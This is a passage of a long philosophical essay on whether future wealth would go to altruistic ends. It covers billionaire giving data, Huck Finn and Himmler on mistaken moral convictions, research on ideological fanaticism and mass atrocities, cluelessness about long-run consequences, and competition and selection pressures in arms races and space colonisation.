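A very rich person's spending therefore depends more on how quickly each want is satisfied than on how strong it is. Strength matters only between wants that are satisfied at similar rates. Forethought agrees with the hopeful argument that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources can be expected to go to whichever preferences are satisfied most slowly, but it sees no guarantee that these preferences will be altruistic.

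For a single donor, it is reasonable to assume that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, since even a billion dollars is small compared with the world's problems. The assumption is less reasonable for a whole civilisation. On theories that put a low upper limit on the value humanity can add, a small share of the resources might achieve most of that value, and it would matter less who got the rest. The example also leaves out bargaining, through which people with different aims might all get more of what they want.

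### Wants that never run out

Self-interest doesn't always have diminishing returns. Forethought imagines people who think 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good for them as 1,000 years, or who want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies just to own them, or want more and more shrines to their own image while knowing that these benefit nobody.

Few people today seem to have strong selfish wants that no amount of wealth could satisfy. Someone who valued years of bliss in proportion to their number would give up a guaranteed 1,000 years for a coin toss between 2,500 years and immediate death, and most people presumably would not. But even a weak want of this kind could determine how a fortune is spent. According to the hopeful argument, someone with a large enough fortune and a faint wish to do good will spend nearly all of it on doing good, because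 their other wants will be satisfied first. By the same reasoning, someone who wants monuments slightly more than they want to do good, and never has enough of them, will spend nearly all of it on monuments.

Competition for rank can absorb unlimited wealth for a different reason. Only one person can have the largest art installation in the galaxy, so two rivals who want it have to respond to each other's spending, and both may spend everything they have without either getting ahead. Making everyone richer would not satisfy them, because their relative positions would stay the same.

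Ideological wants are harder to tell apart from altruism. A believer may think that the millionth convert matters as much as the first, and may live modestly to pay for more missionaries. She isn't selfish, and she probably thinks she is doing good. But unlike someone who wants to do good de dicto, she would go on paying for missionaries even if she learned that her creed was false. Ideology competes with altruism more seriously than luxury does, because ideologues are likely to want resources on the same scale as altruists, and people are less likely to be ashamed of spending on an ideology than of building shrines to themselves.

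### How donors choose causes

People who sincerely want to help others may still not look for the way to do the most good. According to research on charitable giving that Caviola and Greene review in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, most people don't know that some ways of helping do orders of magnitude more good than others, and few try to find out which charities do the most good per dollar. A researcher who studies the psychology of giving told the Future of Life Institute that this is puzzling, because people look for value for money when they buy a home or save for retirement.

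Better information would help some of these donors, but not all. According to Caviola and Greene, most people want to give to a charity that appeals to them emotionally, even if they know that others do more good. They consider this acceptable or even praiseworthy, apparently because they see giving as optional and so think donors may give however they like. The psychologist Stefan Schubert told the Clearer Thinking podcast that people also prefer charities to which they have a personal connection. Low overheads don't guarantee good results, since a charity could spend every dollar on vitamin D for people who don't benefit from it.

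The choice of cause can matter as much as the decision to give. Suppose the best use of money does 100 times as much good per dollar as a donor's favourite cause. If she gives $990 million of her $1 billion fortune to her favourite, she does slightly less good than an equally rich donor who gives $10 million to the best cause and keeps the rest.

Some of this research also casts doubt on the premise that people's desire to help others diminishes slowly as they give more. Caviola and Greene report that saving 1,000 lives feels about the same to people as saving 10. If someone gives mainly for the feeling of having helped, her desire to give may diminish about as quickly as her desire for a bigger house. People also like to split donations among several causes, even when this means helping fewer people, partly because they dislike deciding that some lives should come first. A donor would also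 split her money this way if her desire to help each cause diminished as she gave more to it. The hopeful argument works best for people who care about how much good they do rather than how giving feels, and the evidence suggests that such people are unusual.

### How much the very rich give

Forethought says there is very little correlation between people's wealth and the share of it they give away, and that within rich countries the correlation may even be negative. In the worked example, by contrast, the share rises steeply as people get richer. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at around $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give away only about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

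The $50 billion figure is rough. Forethought starts from an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave a total of $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so Forethought assumes they also gave about a quarter of the money.

Newer figures suggest much the same percentage. Forbes's 2026 list has more than 3,400 billionaires, together worth over $20 trillion, according to Scripps News (2026), and a 5% return on that would be $1 trillion. If they still give $50 billion, the share has fallen to 5% of that return. But the 50 biggest American donors, some of whom aren't billionaires, gave about $16 billion in 2024 and $22.4 billion in 2025, according to AM 590 The Answer, a radio station. If giving by all billionaires grew at the same rate, it would now be about $70 billion, or 7%.

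Forbes also estimates that the 400 richest Americans have given away $366 billion over their lifetimes, or 4.4% of their wealth before giving (Forbes BiH, *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva*, 2026). The figure was 4.6% in 2025 and 5% in 2024. More than 40% of the people on the list have given less than 1%, and about 45 have given nothing or almost nothing. George Soros has given 74% and Warren Buffett 33.5%. Forbes counts only money that has reached charities, so it leaves out the billions that some of these people have put into their own foundations but the foundations have not yet paid out.

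The $366 billion is $47 billion more than the previous year's total. *Who are the world's 34 newest wealthiest individuals?* (BOL News, 2026) reports that the 400 richest Americans owned $6.6 trillion in 2025 and $8 trillion in 2026. The increase in giving was therefore about 14% of what a 5% return on their 2025 wealth would have been, but only about 3% of the actual growth in their wealth. Neither percentage is exact, because the people on the list change from year to year. The data company Altrata counted much less giving, with American billionaires publicly giving or pledging about $185 billion over a decade (Fortune, 2025). These sources differ by a factor of two or more, but all of their figures are far below the 99% in the worked example.

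However, billionaires don't spend the rest on themselves. The average fortune on the Forbes list is about $20 billion, and hardly anyone could spend $19 billion on houses, yachts and dinners. Forethought guesses that philanthropy makes up 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend, since they reinvest most of their income. So the hopeful argument seems right that personal consumption levels off, but most of the money that billionaires don't consume stays invested rather than going to charity. They may be keeping it to control a company, stay high on the list, leave it to their children or give it away later.

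### Whether today's billionaires are a fair guide

If most billionaires are planning to give later, yearly giving figures make them look much less generous than they are. Buffett has promised to give away more than 99% of his wealth. The estate of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid out a $3.1 billion bequest seven years after his death, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026).

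The record of the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half of one's fortune in life or at death, is less encouraging. Fortune (2025) reports that of 22 American signers who had died, eight had met the pledge by then. Some estates may have given more since, as Allen's did. Of the 57 Americans who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation. That percentage leaves out signers who gave away enough to stop being billionaires, so it exaggerates how much richer the group has become. Still, one would expect people who chose to make this promise publicly to be more generous than other billionaires.

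The very rich are also unusual. People who build huge companies may care more than most about winning and keeping control, which they can lose by giving away shares. MacKenzie Scott and her former husband, Jeff Bezos, both owe their fortunes to Amazon, which he founded. Scott has given away 46% of hers (Fortune, 2026), while Forbes estimates that Bezos has given away 1.85% of his (cited in ProPakistani, 2026). One couple is weak evidence, but the difference suggests that other people might spend the same wealth differently. Only 19 of the 50 biggest American donors of 2025 were among the 400 richest Americans (Fortune, 2026). If AI made everyone rich, the preferences of ordinary people would matter more than those of founders.

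Some billionaires may give little because giving well is difficult. Elon Musk, who had given away 0.06% of his fortune by Forbes's estimate, has called philanthropy very hard, according to Fortune (2026). Much better advisers could remove that obstacle for anyone who wanted to give well. Forbes has also announced a "True Net Worth" measure that tracks how much billionaires give away, according to Good Good Good. Rivalry might then lead people who care about rank to give more, without caring more about the good. But a ranking by dollars given would reward a useless gift as much as an excellent one of the same size.

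Future people might give away a smaller share of their wealth than today's billionaires do. At present, a second billion dollars buys its owner very little extra comfort or health, which ought to make it easy to give away. Forethought points out that better technology will offer more ways to spend money on oneself. If a billionaire could buy another thousand years of life, or another thousand copies of himself, he would find it much harder to give away the second billion.

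None of this evidence can show what people would do with a billion times today's wealth. At that scale, the desire to control a company might be satisfied, as the desire for houses is now, and weak altruism or weak ideology might then determine how people spend the rest. Present spending doesn't show which of the two is more common, because either can motivate the same gift. For example, Soros's foundations have given billions to human-rights and democracy groups, but the amounts don't show whether he would stop if he learned that another cause mattered more.

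Societies may also spend their wealth differently from the individuals in them. Shulman observes that people donate a much smaller share of their income than they vote to pay in taxes. This can make sense even for people who care very little about others. Suppose each of a million voters values a dollar spent on doing good a thousandth as much as a dollar for herself. None would donate. But a tax of $1 each would raise $1 million for doing good. Each voter would value that as much as $1,000 of her own, so all would vote for the tax. Taxes are an imperfect measure of altruism, since they also pay for roads and pensions that the voters expect to use. If the voters cared about spreading a creed instead, they would have the same reason to vote for a tax to fund it.

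## Acting on mistaken moral convictions

Voters who tax themselves to spread a creed are acting on their moral beliefs, but they do good only if the creed is good. Weakness of will, indifference and self-serving excuses stop people from doing what they think is right, which protects others when what they think is right is terrible.

Suppose a society holds a moral belief that is correct with probability *p*. Compared with doing nothing, acting on the belief would do an amount of good *G* if it is correct and an amount of harm *H* if it is not. If the society acts on the belief with probability *f*, the expected value is *f* × [*pG* − (1 − *p*)*H*]. Closing the gap between belief and action means raising *f*, which helps only if the amount in brackets is positive. If *H* equals *G*, the belief needs to be more likely right than wrong. If *H* is ten times *G*, the belief needs to be more than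 about 91% likely to be right. For beliefs that call for killing or enslaving people, *H* is usually much larger than *G*.

### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) compares people who held bad moral beliefs but differed greatly in how much sympathy they felt for others. He calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles, and he expects readers to agree about his examples. By sympathy he means any fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to hurt someone. It can move people to act, but it isn't a judgement about what they ought to do.

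In Mark Twain's novel, Huck and Jim travel down the Mississippi towards the place where Jim will be free. Huck's conscience torments him for helping Jim escape from his owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. Huck is shocked when Jim says that he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them. Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether his companion is black or white, Huck says he is white. Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour handing Jim over. Only a feeling holds him back, and Huck concludes that he is too weak to do right.

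Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and the Nazi concentration camps, had the strength to act against his sympathies, which Huck lacked. In a speech to SS generals, he praised them for having seen a thousand corpses lying side by side and "remained decent fellows". He thought a strong man should keep his sympathies but act against them. When his physician, Felix Kersten, protested at the plan to exterminate the Jews, Himmler replied that it would be a great burden for him to bear. Kersten attributed Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions to this inner conflict. Bennett concludes that Himmler had a morality and followed it despite his sympathy.

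Himmler may not have been sincere, since he needed the generals to go on killing and had a motive to tell them they were decent. But the historian Claudia Koonz, in *The Nazi Conscience*, also treats Nazism as having a morality of its own. She finds its basis in a slogan that the political theorist Carl Schmitt paraphrased in 1933, that not every being with a human face is human. People who believed this could be conscientious towards one another and still murder those they excluded.

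Bennett's remaining example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who seems to have felt no conflict. Edwards thought that God is infinitely excellent, so any offence against him is infinitely bad and deserves eternal torment. He expected the saved to rejoice at the sight of the damned. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's, although Edwards tormented nobody and left the punishment to God.

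After saving Jim, Huck decides to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest. Bennett doesn't recommend this, because sympathy fails people when they are angry, depressed or self-absorbed, and principles can still guide them then. Sympathy can also be a bad guide, as when a mother wants to keep the doctor away from her sick and frightened child. Bennett advises keeping one's principles open to revision under pressure from sympathy. He thinks this happened to the poet Wilfred Owen, whom the First World War turned from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. But he also thinks that someone fighting the Nazis would have been right not to let the horrors of that war make him a pacifist. He offers no rule for telling the two situations apart, and it is hard to see what rule a person with bad principles would apply correctly.

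### Whether Huck deserves praise

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck does more than give in to a feeling. In *Moral Worth*, she argues that people deserve praise for acting rightly when they respond to the features that make the action right, whether or not they recognise these as moral reasons. A grocer who charges fair prices only to protect his profits deserves no praise, and neither does a Jewish extremist who refrains from murdering a woman only because he believes that Jews must not kill fellow Jews. The extremist wants to do what is right, and he does it, but his reason has nothing to do with why murder is wrong.

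Arpaly calls Huck's behaviour "inverse akrasia", after the Greek word for weakness of will, because he does the right thing against his own judgement. On her reading, the journey has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, though he never puts this into words and his opinions are still racist. He reacts to Jim as an equal, even apologising to him, which his society would consider unthinkable. According to *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007), she believes Twain intended this reading. Jim's being a person is what makes it right to help him, so Huck acts for the right reason without knowing it.

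Arpaly also thinks the credit a person deserves depends on how deep their concern is. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, complained in his diaries of attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he blamed on tiredness and easily overcame. Suppose that one evening he had been too tired to resist such an attack and had let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Arpaly thinks he would deserve hardly any credit, because his compassion was so shallow compared with his racism.

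James Montmarquet (2012), in *Huck Finn, Aristotle, and Anti-Intellectualism in Moral Psychology*, objects that Bennett and Arpaly confuse praise with the absence of blame. Huck may be blameless for not believing that he should help Jim, since nobody taught him so, but that doesn't make him praiseworthy. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) replies to Montmarquet, defending Huck by appealing to how people ordinarily respond to one another. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, sets a stricter standard than Arpaly's. A person must care about doing what is right and also know that the action is right, so Huck could meet the standard only if he somehow knew what he sincerely denied.

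Whether or not Huck deserves praise, his kind of goodness is limited. He cares about Jim de re, after sharing a raft with him, but it never occurs to him that slavery itself might be wrong. Arpaly herself thinks that correct moral beliefs matter, because someone who mistakes his virtues for vices is likely to try to get rid of them, and because people need to think well about moral questions to vote well. She discusses Hans Miklas, a character in a novel by Klaus Mann. Miklas's concern for justice is real, but his beliefs lead him to support the Nazis. He joins the party partly because he wants social justice and is disgusted by corruption. When he sees what the regime is like, he denounces it publicly, knowing that this will destroy him.

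### What makes a conviction fanatical

Some people have almost none of the weakness that saved Jim. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay by David Althaus and co-authors, points out that fanatics are in one narrow sense more consistent than ordinary people. They follow their beliefs through, whereas most people avoid the uncomfortable implications of theirs or are too lazy to act on them.

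Althaus and his co-authors give ideological fanaticism three features:

1. Dogmatic certainty. Believers think they have found an infallible authority, such as a holy book, a leader or a party. The Khmer Rouge taught that their organisation could not make mistakes.
2. Hatred of an out-group. Believers divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them".
3. Readiness to use any means, including brutal violence.

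These features strengthen one another. When believers regard a doctrine as beyond doubt, they conclude that people who reject it are wicked rather than mistaken, which encourages hatred. Hatred protects their certainty, because they see no need to listen to objections from people they consider evil. If they think victory over evil would bring paradise, almost any violence seems justified. They also compete to prove their loyalty by taking more extreme positions and punishing the slightest dissent, so they stop hearing doubts from their own side too.

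People can have each feature to a different degree, and the most dangerous fanatics are high in all three. The essay imagines a "Bayesian Nazi", who assigns probabilities to his racial theories and updates them on evidence. He might still do great harm, but he could change his mind.

Strong conviction alone doesn't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he was open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. The line between conviction and fanaticism isn't always so clear, however. Althaus and his co-authors also cite research by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who found that people with stronger moral convictions are less tolerant and less cooperative. And if Bennett is right that the Allies should have fought Hitler, opposing violence can't be essential to avoiding fanaticism. For the long run,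 the most useful difference between King and Himmler is that King was open to evidence and so could have found out if he was wrong.

Fanaticism also differs from malevolence, by which the essay means traits such as sadism, psychopathy and narcissism. A sadist enjoys other people's suffering, while a fanatic may find it sickening but think it necessary, as Himmler apparently did. Malevolent people mostly act in their own interest, but many fanatics will die for their cause. The two often occur together in leaders, and the essay names Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. Their followers were often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and better arguments or better lives might have turned some of them away.

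### The deadliest atrocities since 1800

Althaus and his co-authors listed 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together these killed 266 million people, and the ten deadliest account for 181 million, or 68%. The researchers judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which killed over 20 million people, and the mass killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to competition between great powers and King Leopold II's rule of the Congo mainly to greed, though they see some influence from nationalism and colonial racism even there.

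The ranking depends on several choices, most of which the essay discusses openly.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only intentional killing | Leaves out famines in British India (25 to 30 million deaths) and in Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million), but keeps the Ukrainian famine that Stalin deliberately made worse |
| Start in 1800 | Leaves out most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed over 15 million people |
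| Ignore world population | Adjusting for it would probably bring in the Napoleonic Wars and reduce eight out of ten to seven |
| Split the Second World War into three entries | Treating it as one would make room for two smaller events |
| Include disease and starvation deaths for the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo | Raises their tolls; violence directly caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese conflicts |

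The main finding holds under most of these changes. The Second World War, Stalin's and Mao's regimes and the Taiping Rebellion together almost certainly killed over 100 million people, however they are grouped. But the cases are not independent, because the war accounts for three entries and Stalin and Mao belonged to the same communist tradition. As with the 49 countries that abolished slavery, a few historical events produce much of the pattern.

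People also kill deliberately for land, money and power, as Leopold's agents did, so counting only intentional deaths does not guarantee the result. The definition of a "major driver" is a bigger problem. Fanaticism qualifies if it was among the handful of most important causes, which is a matter of judgement, and Althaus and his co-authors say they are not historians. They also say that competition for power was present in essentially all of the atrocities, so the same question about the pursuit of power might get a score of ten out of ten. The data provide much better support for the claim that fanaticism often contributes to the worst killing than for the claim that it contributes more than anything else.

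### Whether reflection would remove fanatical aims

Many people who hope for a good future expect reflection to correct bad values over time. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier piece by Althaus, argues that fanaticism is unusually hard to correct because fanatical ideologies forbid questioning and treat doubt as evil. Believers would want to lock in their values before anyone could change them.

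Appealing to a fanatic's idealised values may not help either. On one well-known definition, these are what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished they were. But a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less troubled by doubt. According to Althaus and his co-authors, he often wants most of all to see his beliefs vindicated, and may try to change reality when it doesn't match them. They mention Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true.

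How worrying this is depends on who chooses the method of reflection. Nazism relied on false claims about race and a Jewish conspiracy, and a method that made believers accept the facts would lead them to give up those claims. But if everyone reflects by standards they already accept, as many antirealists would allow, a fanatic can reject the facts on the authority of his leader. Fanatics do sometimes change. Megan Phelps-Roper left the Westboro Baptist Church after years of debate with outsiders. But a regime with advanced AI could prevent such conversations, and its rulers could use advisers that never questioned the creed.

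### Why power makes final aims matter more

Natural and accidental causes such as disease, hunger and old age now do far more harm than deliberate cruelty. Technology has already greatly reduced deaths from infection and starvation. If people eventually gain control over most of what happens to them, the harm that remains will depend much more on what powerful people want for its own sake. Althaus and his co-authors therefore count only intentional killing, which they think is better evidence of people's final aims than a failed harvest is. Althaus adds in a comment that much of today's politics concerns means, such as how to create jobs or make things affordable. In a world of abundance, there would be fewer such questions to argue about, and more disagreements would be about final values.

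Selfish people may also be easier to bargain with than people acting on mistaken moral convictions. A factory owner whose methods cause suffering usually doesn't want the suffering, so others can pay him to use gentler methods. Someone who thinks his victims deserve to suffer can't accept such an offer without giving up what he wants.

People with advanced technology might be able to build the kind of hell that Edwards preached about. The essay reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries that examined whether anyone would want to. Of the 1,084 respondents who met the criteria for analysis, 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey held all three of these views: that if hell didn't exist we should create it to punish evil people, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

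These figures probably overstate how many people would do it. The respondents were not representative, many contradicted themselves, and agreeing with a strange hypothetical has no consequences. Someone who ticks "forever" in an online survey may recoil from a single person screaming, as Huck would. Technology could remove this safeguard too, because an official who orders a punishment and never sees it has much less sympathy to overcome than Himmler's men did.

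Better technology doesn't always reduce unintended harm. Factory farming has made meat cheaper but causes enormous animal suffering, which hardly anyone wants. Althaus hopes that further progress will make it cheap to spare animals this suffering, and since most people put some value on animals' welfare, that might be enough to end it. If he is wrong, indifference could do as much damage in the long run as fanaticism.

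### Conquest, pretexts and liberal confidence

Critics of the essay have argued that conquerors don't need an ideology. The Mongols killed on a vast scale to build an empire that, in its early years, tolerated many religions. European colonisers had far better weapons than the people whose land they took, and would have wanted the land whatever they believed. Removing fanaticism might have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan. These critics see unequal power as the underlying problem and would spread power so that people can defend themselves.

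The essay's defenders reply that power does not always lead to killing. The United States was far stronger than any rival between about 1990 and 2015, and there were relatively few large wars. They also think ordinary conquerors would be less dangerous than fanatics in the very long run, because conquerors have no reason to torment people forever and will accept a good bargain. However, a single 25-year period is weak evidence. The proposals are also compatible. Edwards's case suggests that fanatics without power can do little, so dividing power limits the damage from both fanatics and conquerors.

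A related objection is that ideology often serves as a pretext. Germany had grievances after the First World War, and Chinese rebels had real complaints against their government, so wars might have broken out anyway. This may be true of many wars. But leaders who use an ideology only as a pretext for gaining power should drop it when it starts to weaken them, and some kept theirs. The Nazis drove out Jewish scientists, many of whom went on to help the Allies, and rejected relativity as "Jewish physics". Stalin's Great Purge, in which the secret police tortured people into confessing to imaginary treason, weakened his own country. Such self-inflicted losses are hard to explain unless at least some of the people responsible believed what they said, or feared others who did.

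Confident, seemingly rational views have also done great harm, and this is the most uncomfortable objection for liberal readers. In 1965–66, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in an anti-communist purge, with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments that spoke of freedom and democracy. Althaus answers that fanatical anti-communism drove this support, and that liberal states were betraying their own principles. But communists can make the same excuse for Stalin, and if every atrocity that a liberal state supports counts as fanaticism or betrayal, no atrocity can count against liberalism.

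Althaus's better reply is that liberal democracies can discover their crimes and stop them, because they have free newspapers, independent courts and elections. By the essay's count, democracies caused less than 3% of deaths from the largest episodes of mass violence, or under 8 million. But that count excludes the famines in British India, which killed more than three times as many people. The essay says laissez-faire economic ideology made those famines worse. Britain was only partly democratic at the time, and Indians could not vote its government out. British officials did not set out to starve anyone, and neither, it seems, did the planners of Mao's Great Leap Forward. Both groups were confident in mistaken theories and had the power to keep applying them while people died.

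## Limits on carrying out a correct moral aim

People who know what is good, and want it more than comfort, status or victory for a creed, may still fail to bring it about. They may not know which actions will work, they may lose to rivals with worse aims, or others may have made the most important decisions before they arrived.

### Unpredictable consequences

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Stopping slightly changes the timing of both people's journeys, so they delay or hurry others by a few seconds. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Different children will therefore exist, and the consequences of stopping will include everything they and their descendants do.

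These effects don't fade with time, and they don't reliably cancel out. The total of thousands of good and bad effects usually ends up far from zero, just as someone who takes thousands of random steps usually ends up far from the start. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another. But she thinks this is mostly harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which ignoring her does. These possibilities cancel in a calculation of expected value, leaving the foreseeable benefit of helping her.

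Greaves worries more about cases where there are serious but conflicting reasons to expect particular long-run effects. Bednets save children from malaria, but they also affect population size, and there are reasonable arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Suppose saving a life does 1 unit of direct good and has a long-run effect of either +10 or −10. If the bad effect is 40% likely, the expected value is 3. If it is 60% likely, the expected value is −1. Someone who can't say which probability is more reasonable can't say whether the bednets do more good than harm in expectation. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails, so the problem arises even in the case of the old lady.

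In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) thinks all choices are like the bednets. Many consequences are of kinds nobody has thought of, so he considers any overall estimate arbitrary and concludes that total consequences give an impartial altruist no reason to prefer any act to any other. One critic objects that people also lack complete models when they make everyday decisions, yet aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that people understand the causes at work in everyday life far better. That is true, but the difference is one of degree, and it is hard to show that our ignorance about the far future is deep enough to make even a rough guess worthless.

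Under DiGiovanni's argument, rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion remain as good a guide as before. Alice, who simply wants to help the poor, can keep helping them. But someone whose only aim is to do whatever is best overall may have no basis for choosing what to do. A rival who just wants to own more galaxies can count them, so his task is much easier.

### Races that nobody wants

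In "Can goodness compete?", a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values could survive long competition with other values. He sets aside the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people give them. He expects AI systems to eventually do almost every job better than humans, but their work could still serve human values, as a security guard's work serves the parents who hired him to protect their children. Even then, competition could make everyone worse off or favour those with worse values. Carlsmith thinks people too often confuse these two problems, which need different remedies.

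An arms race can make everyone worse off. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build a large arsenal. Each cell of the table shows how well things go for A, then for B, on an invented scale.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| A arms | 12, 1 | 4, 4 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 12 by arming and 10 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 4 by arming and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get 4, although each could have had 10 if both had held back. Even two well-meaning countries could end up with this result if each trusted only itself with power.

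They can escape through an enforceable agreement. A treaty with a penalty of more than 3 for arming would make holding back the better choice for each country whatever the other did, and both would want to sign it. Carlsmith admits that this is hard in practice, because commitments have to be credible and stable. He is still optimistic about avoiding many such races, since everyone involved wants to avoid them and better technology may help people coordinate.

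Now suppose that B loves weapons for their own sake and gets an extra 15 whenever it arms. If both arm, A still gets 4, but B gets 19. B therefore prefers the arms race to mutual restraint by 9 points. A would gain only 6 from mutual restraint, so B would still prefer the arms race even if A offered it that whole gain.

### Copying a rival's strategy

What Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption is roughly that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy that works for others. Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian competing against a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both need resources, so both can gather and defend them in the same way. They differ only at the end, when the utilitarian makes happy beings and the machine makes paperclips. If the assumption is true and the utilitarian starts with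 30% of the resources, she can expect to finish with about 30%.

Rivals who only want to expand would break the assumption, because anyone who wants resources for another purpose is at a disadvantage against them. Carlsmith calls such rivals "locusts", though he came to regret the word because it suggests pests. If a locust civilisation finds that burning a whole galaxy would get its ships to the next one 1% sooner, it burns the galaxy, because it has no other use for it. A utilitarian who does the same keeps up but has nothing left to make anyone happy with, while one who doesn't arrives second. The paperclip-maker faces the same choice.

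Good values could also be a handicap in more ordinary ways. A good agent may refuse to lie, steal, or use methods that involve suffering or tyranny. It may have to protect frail biological humans and put effort into making sure that its successors share its values. It may also stop to consider whether its plan will cause suffering. A rival that skips this step moves faster, even if it would have rejected the plan on reflection.

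However, Carlsmith concedes that he is cheating a little, because he can choose the good agent's opponent from all possible value systems. It would be astonishing if good values did at least as well as every one of them. Many bad agents would have handicaps of their own, such as a creed that forbids certain weapons or a ruler who must be kept alive. So the fact that some conceivable values would beat good ones is grounds for pessimism only if there is also reason to expect such values to appear and spread.

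### Selection for expansion

In *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, Jim Buhler argues that the values best suited to survival, replication and expansion will eventually predominate, and that there is no reason to expect the moral truth to be among them. This is one of his reasons for doubting that agents will meet all seven of his conditions for doing what is objectively best.

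He imagines that Denmark has found the moral truth, which tells it to produce as much of something valuable and as little of something bad as possible. France just wants to occupy as much of space as it can. The Danes must divide their efforts between expanding and making sure that their colonies do more good than harm. They might even conclude that they shouldn't colonise space at all. The French can put everything into ships and weapons. Suppose that both start with equal resources, and that France grows by 2% a year while Denmark's precautions hold it to 1.8%. After 1,000 years Denmark has only about 12% of their combined resources, even though the Danes' moral beliefs haven't changed.

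Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, traces the idea to earlier work. Nick Bostrom (2004) explored futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisations but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. Before him, the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how selection would affect a wave of interstellar colonists. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, colonies are free to act on them, the first to reach an empty star system gets it, and the process lasts a long time.

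His main result is that the leading edge is stable only when, on average, one ship from each colony survives to found another. If the average were higher, colonists could multiply while keeping up with the edge. Some of them could then leave a little earlier or fly a little further and pull ahead without dying out, forming a new edge. At a stable edge, colonists therefore put all they can into moving on, and a colony that kept back some of its resources for art or happiness would fall behind.

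*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* distinguishes this competition among the members of one civilisation from competition between civilisations. Buhler expects competition within a civilisation to matter much more because there is more room for selection there, unless values are locked in early. One commenter thought even that effect was fairly weak, because the people now competing to control advanced AI seem somewhat hungrier for power than average, but not drastically so. Buhler replied that the relevant race is the one into space, which has hardly begun.

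### How strong the selection would be

The pressure in Hanson's model is greatest at the frontier, and most people may not live there. If the frontier is the outermost 1% of a sphere's radius, it contains about 3% of the volume. A commenter on Buhler's post argued that people in the interior might be descended from fast expanders but wouldn't face the same pressure, and that conditions there would favour long-term survival and the efficient use of materials.

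Wei Dai had raised a similar point in March 1998, when he asked Hanson whether the pressure would affect competing regions only at their borders, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said one would need a model to tell. In his paper, few colonists remain far behind the frontier, and those who do hurry to catch up. Yet the model also allows for large amounts of unused resources in regions that the wave of colonists has passed. Denmark could benefit from those resources if some Danes were still there to use them.

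*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* recounts Carl Shulman's 2012 argument that people who want to fill the universe with rich, happy lives could first expand nearly as fast as "locusts", which care only about expanding, and create those lives later. Their ships would need to carry only some extra instructions. If these slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. Because the expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach, the delay would never grow large enough to matter.

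This is a good answer for aims that can wait, but it helps the Danes less, because their precautions have to come before or during expansion. If the fastest ships depend on suffering workers, or if nobody yet knows whether colonising space is a good idea, happy lives at the end don't remove the problem. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk likewise worried that a race to launch probes would disadvantage people who want more time to reflect.

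There may also be too few generations for selection to have much effect. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection can act many times, whereas long-range colonisation would involve only a few generations. If nearly every civilisation can approach the speed of light, those with a mild wish to expand may also spread almost as fast as those obsessed with it.

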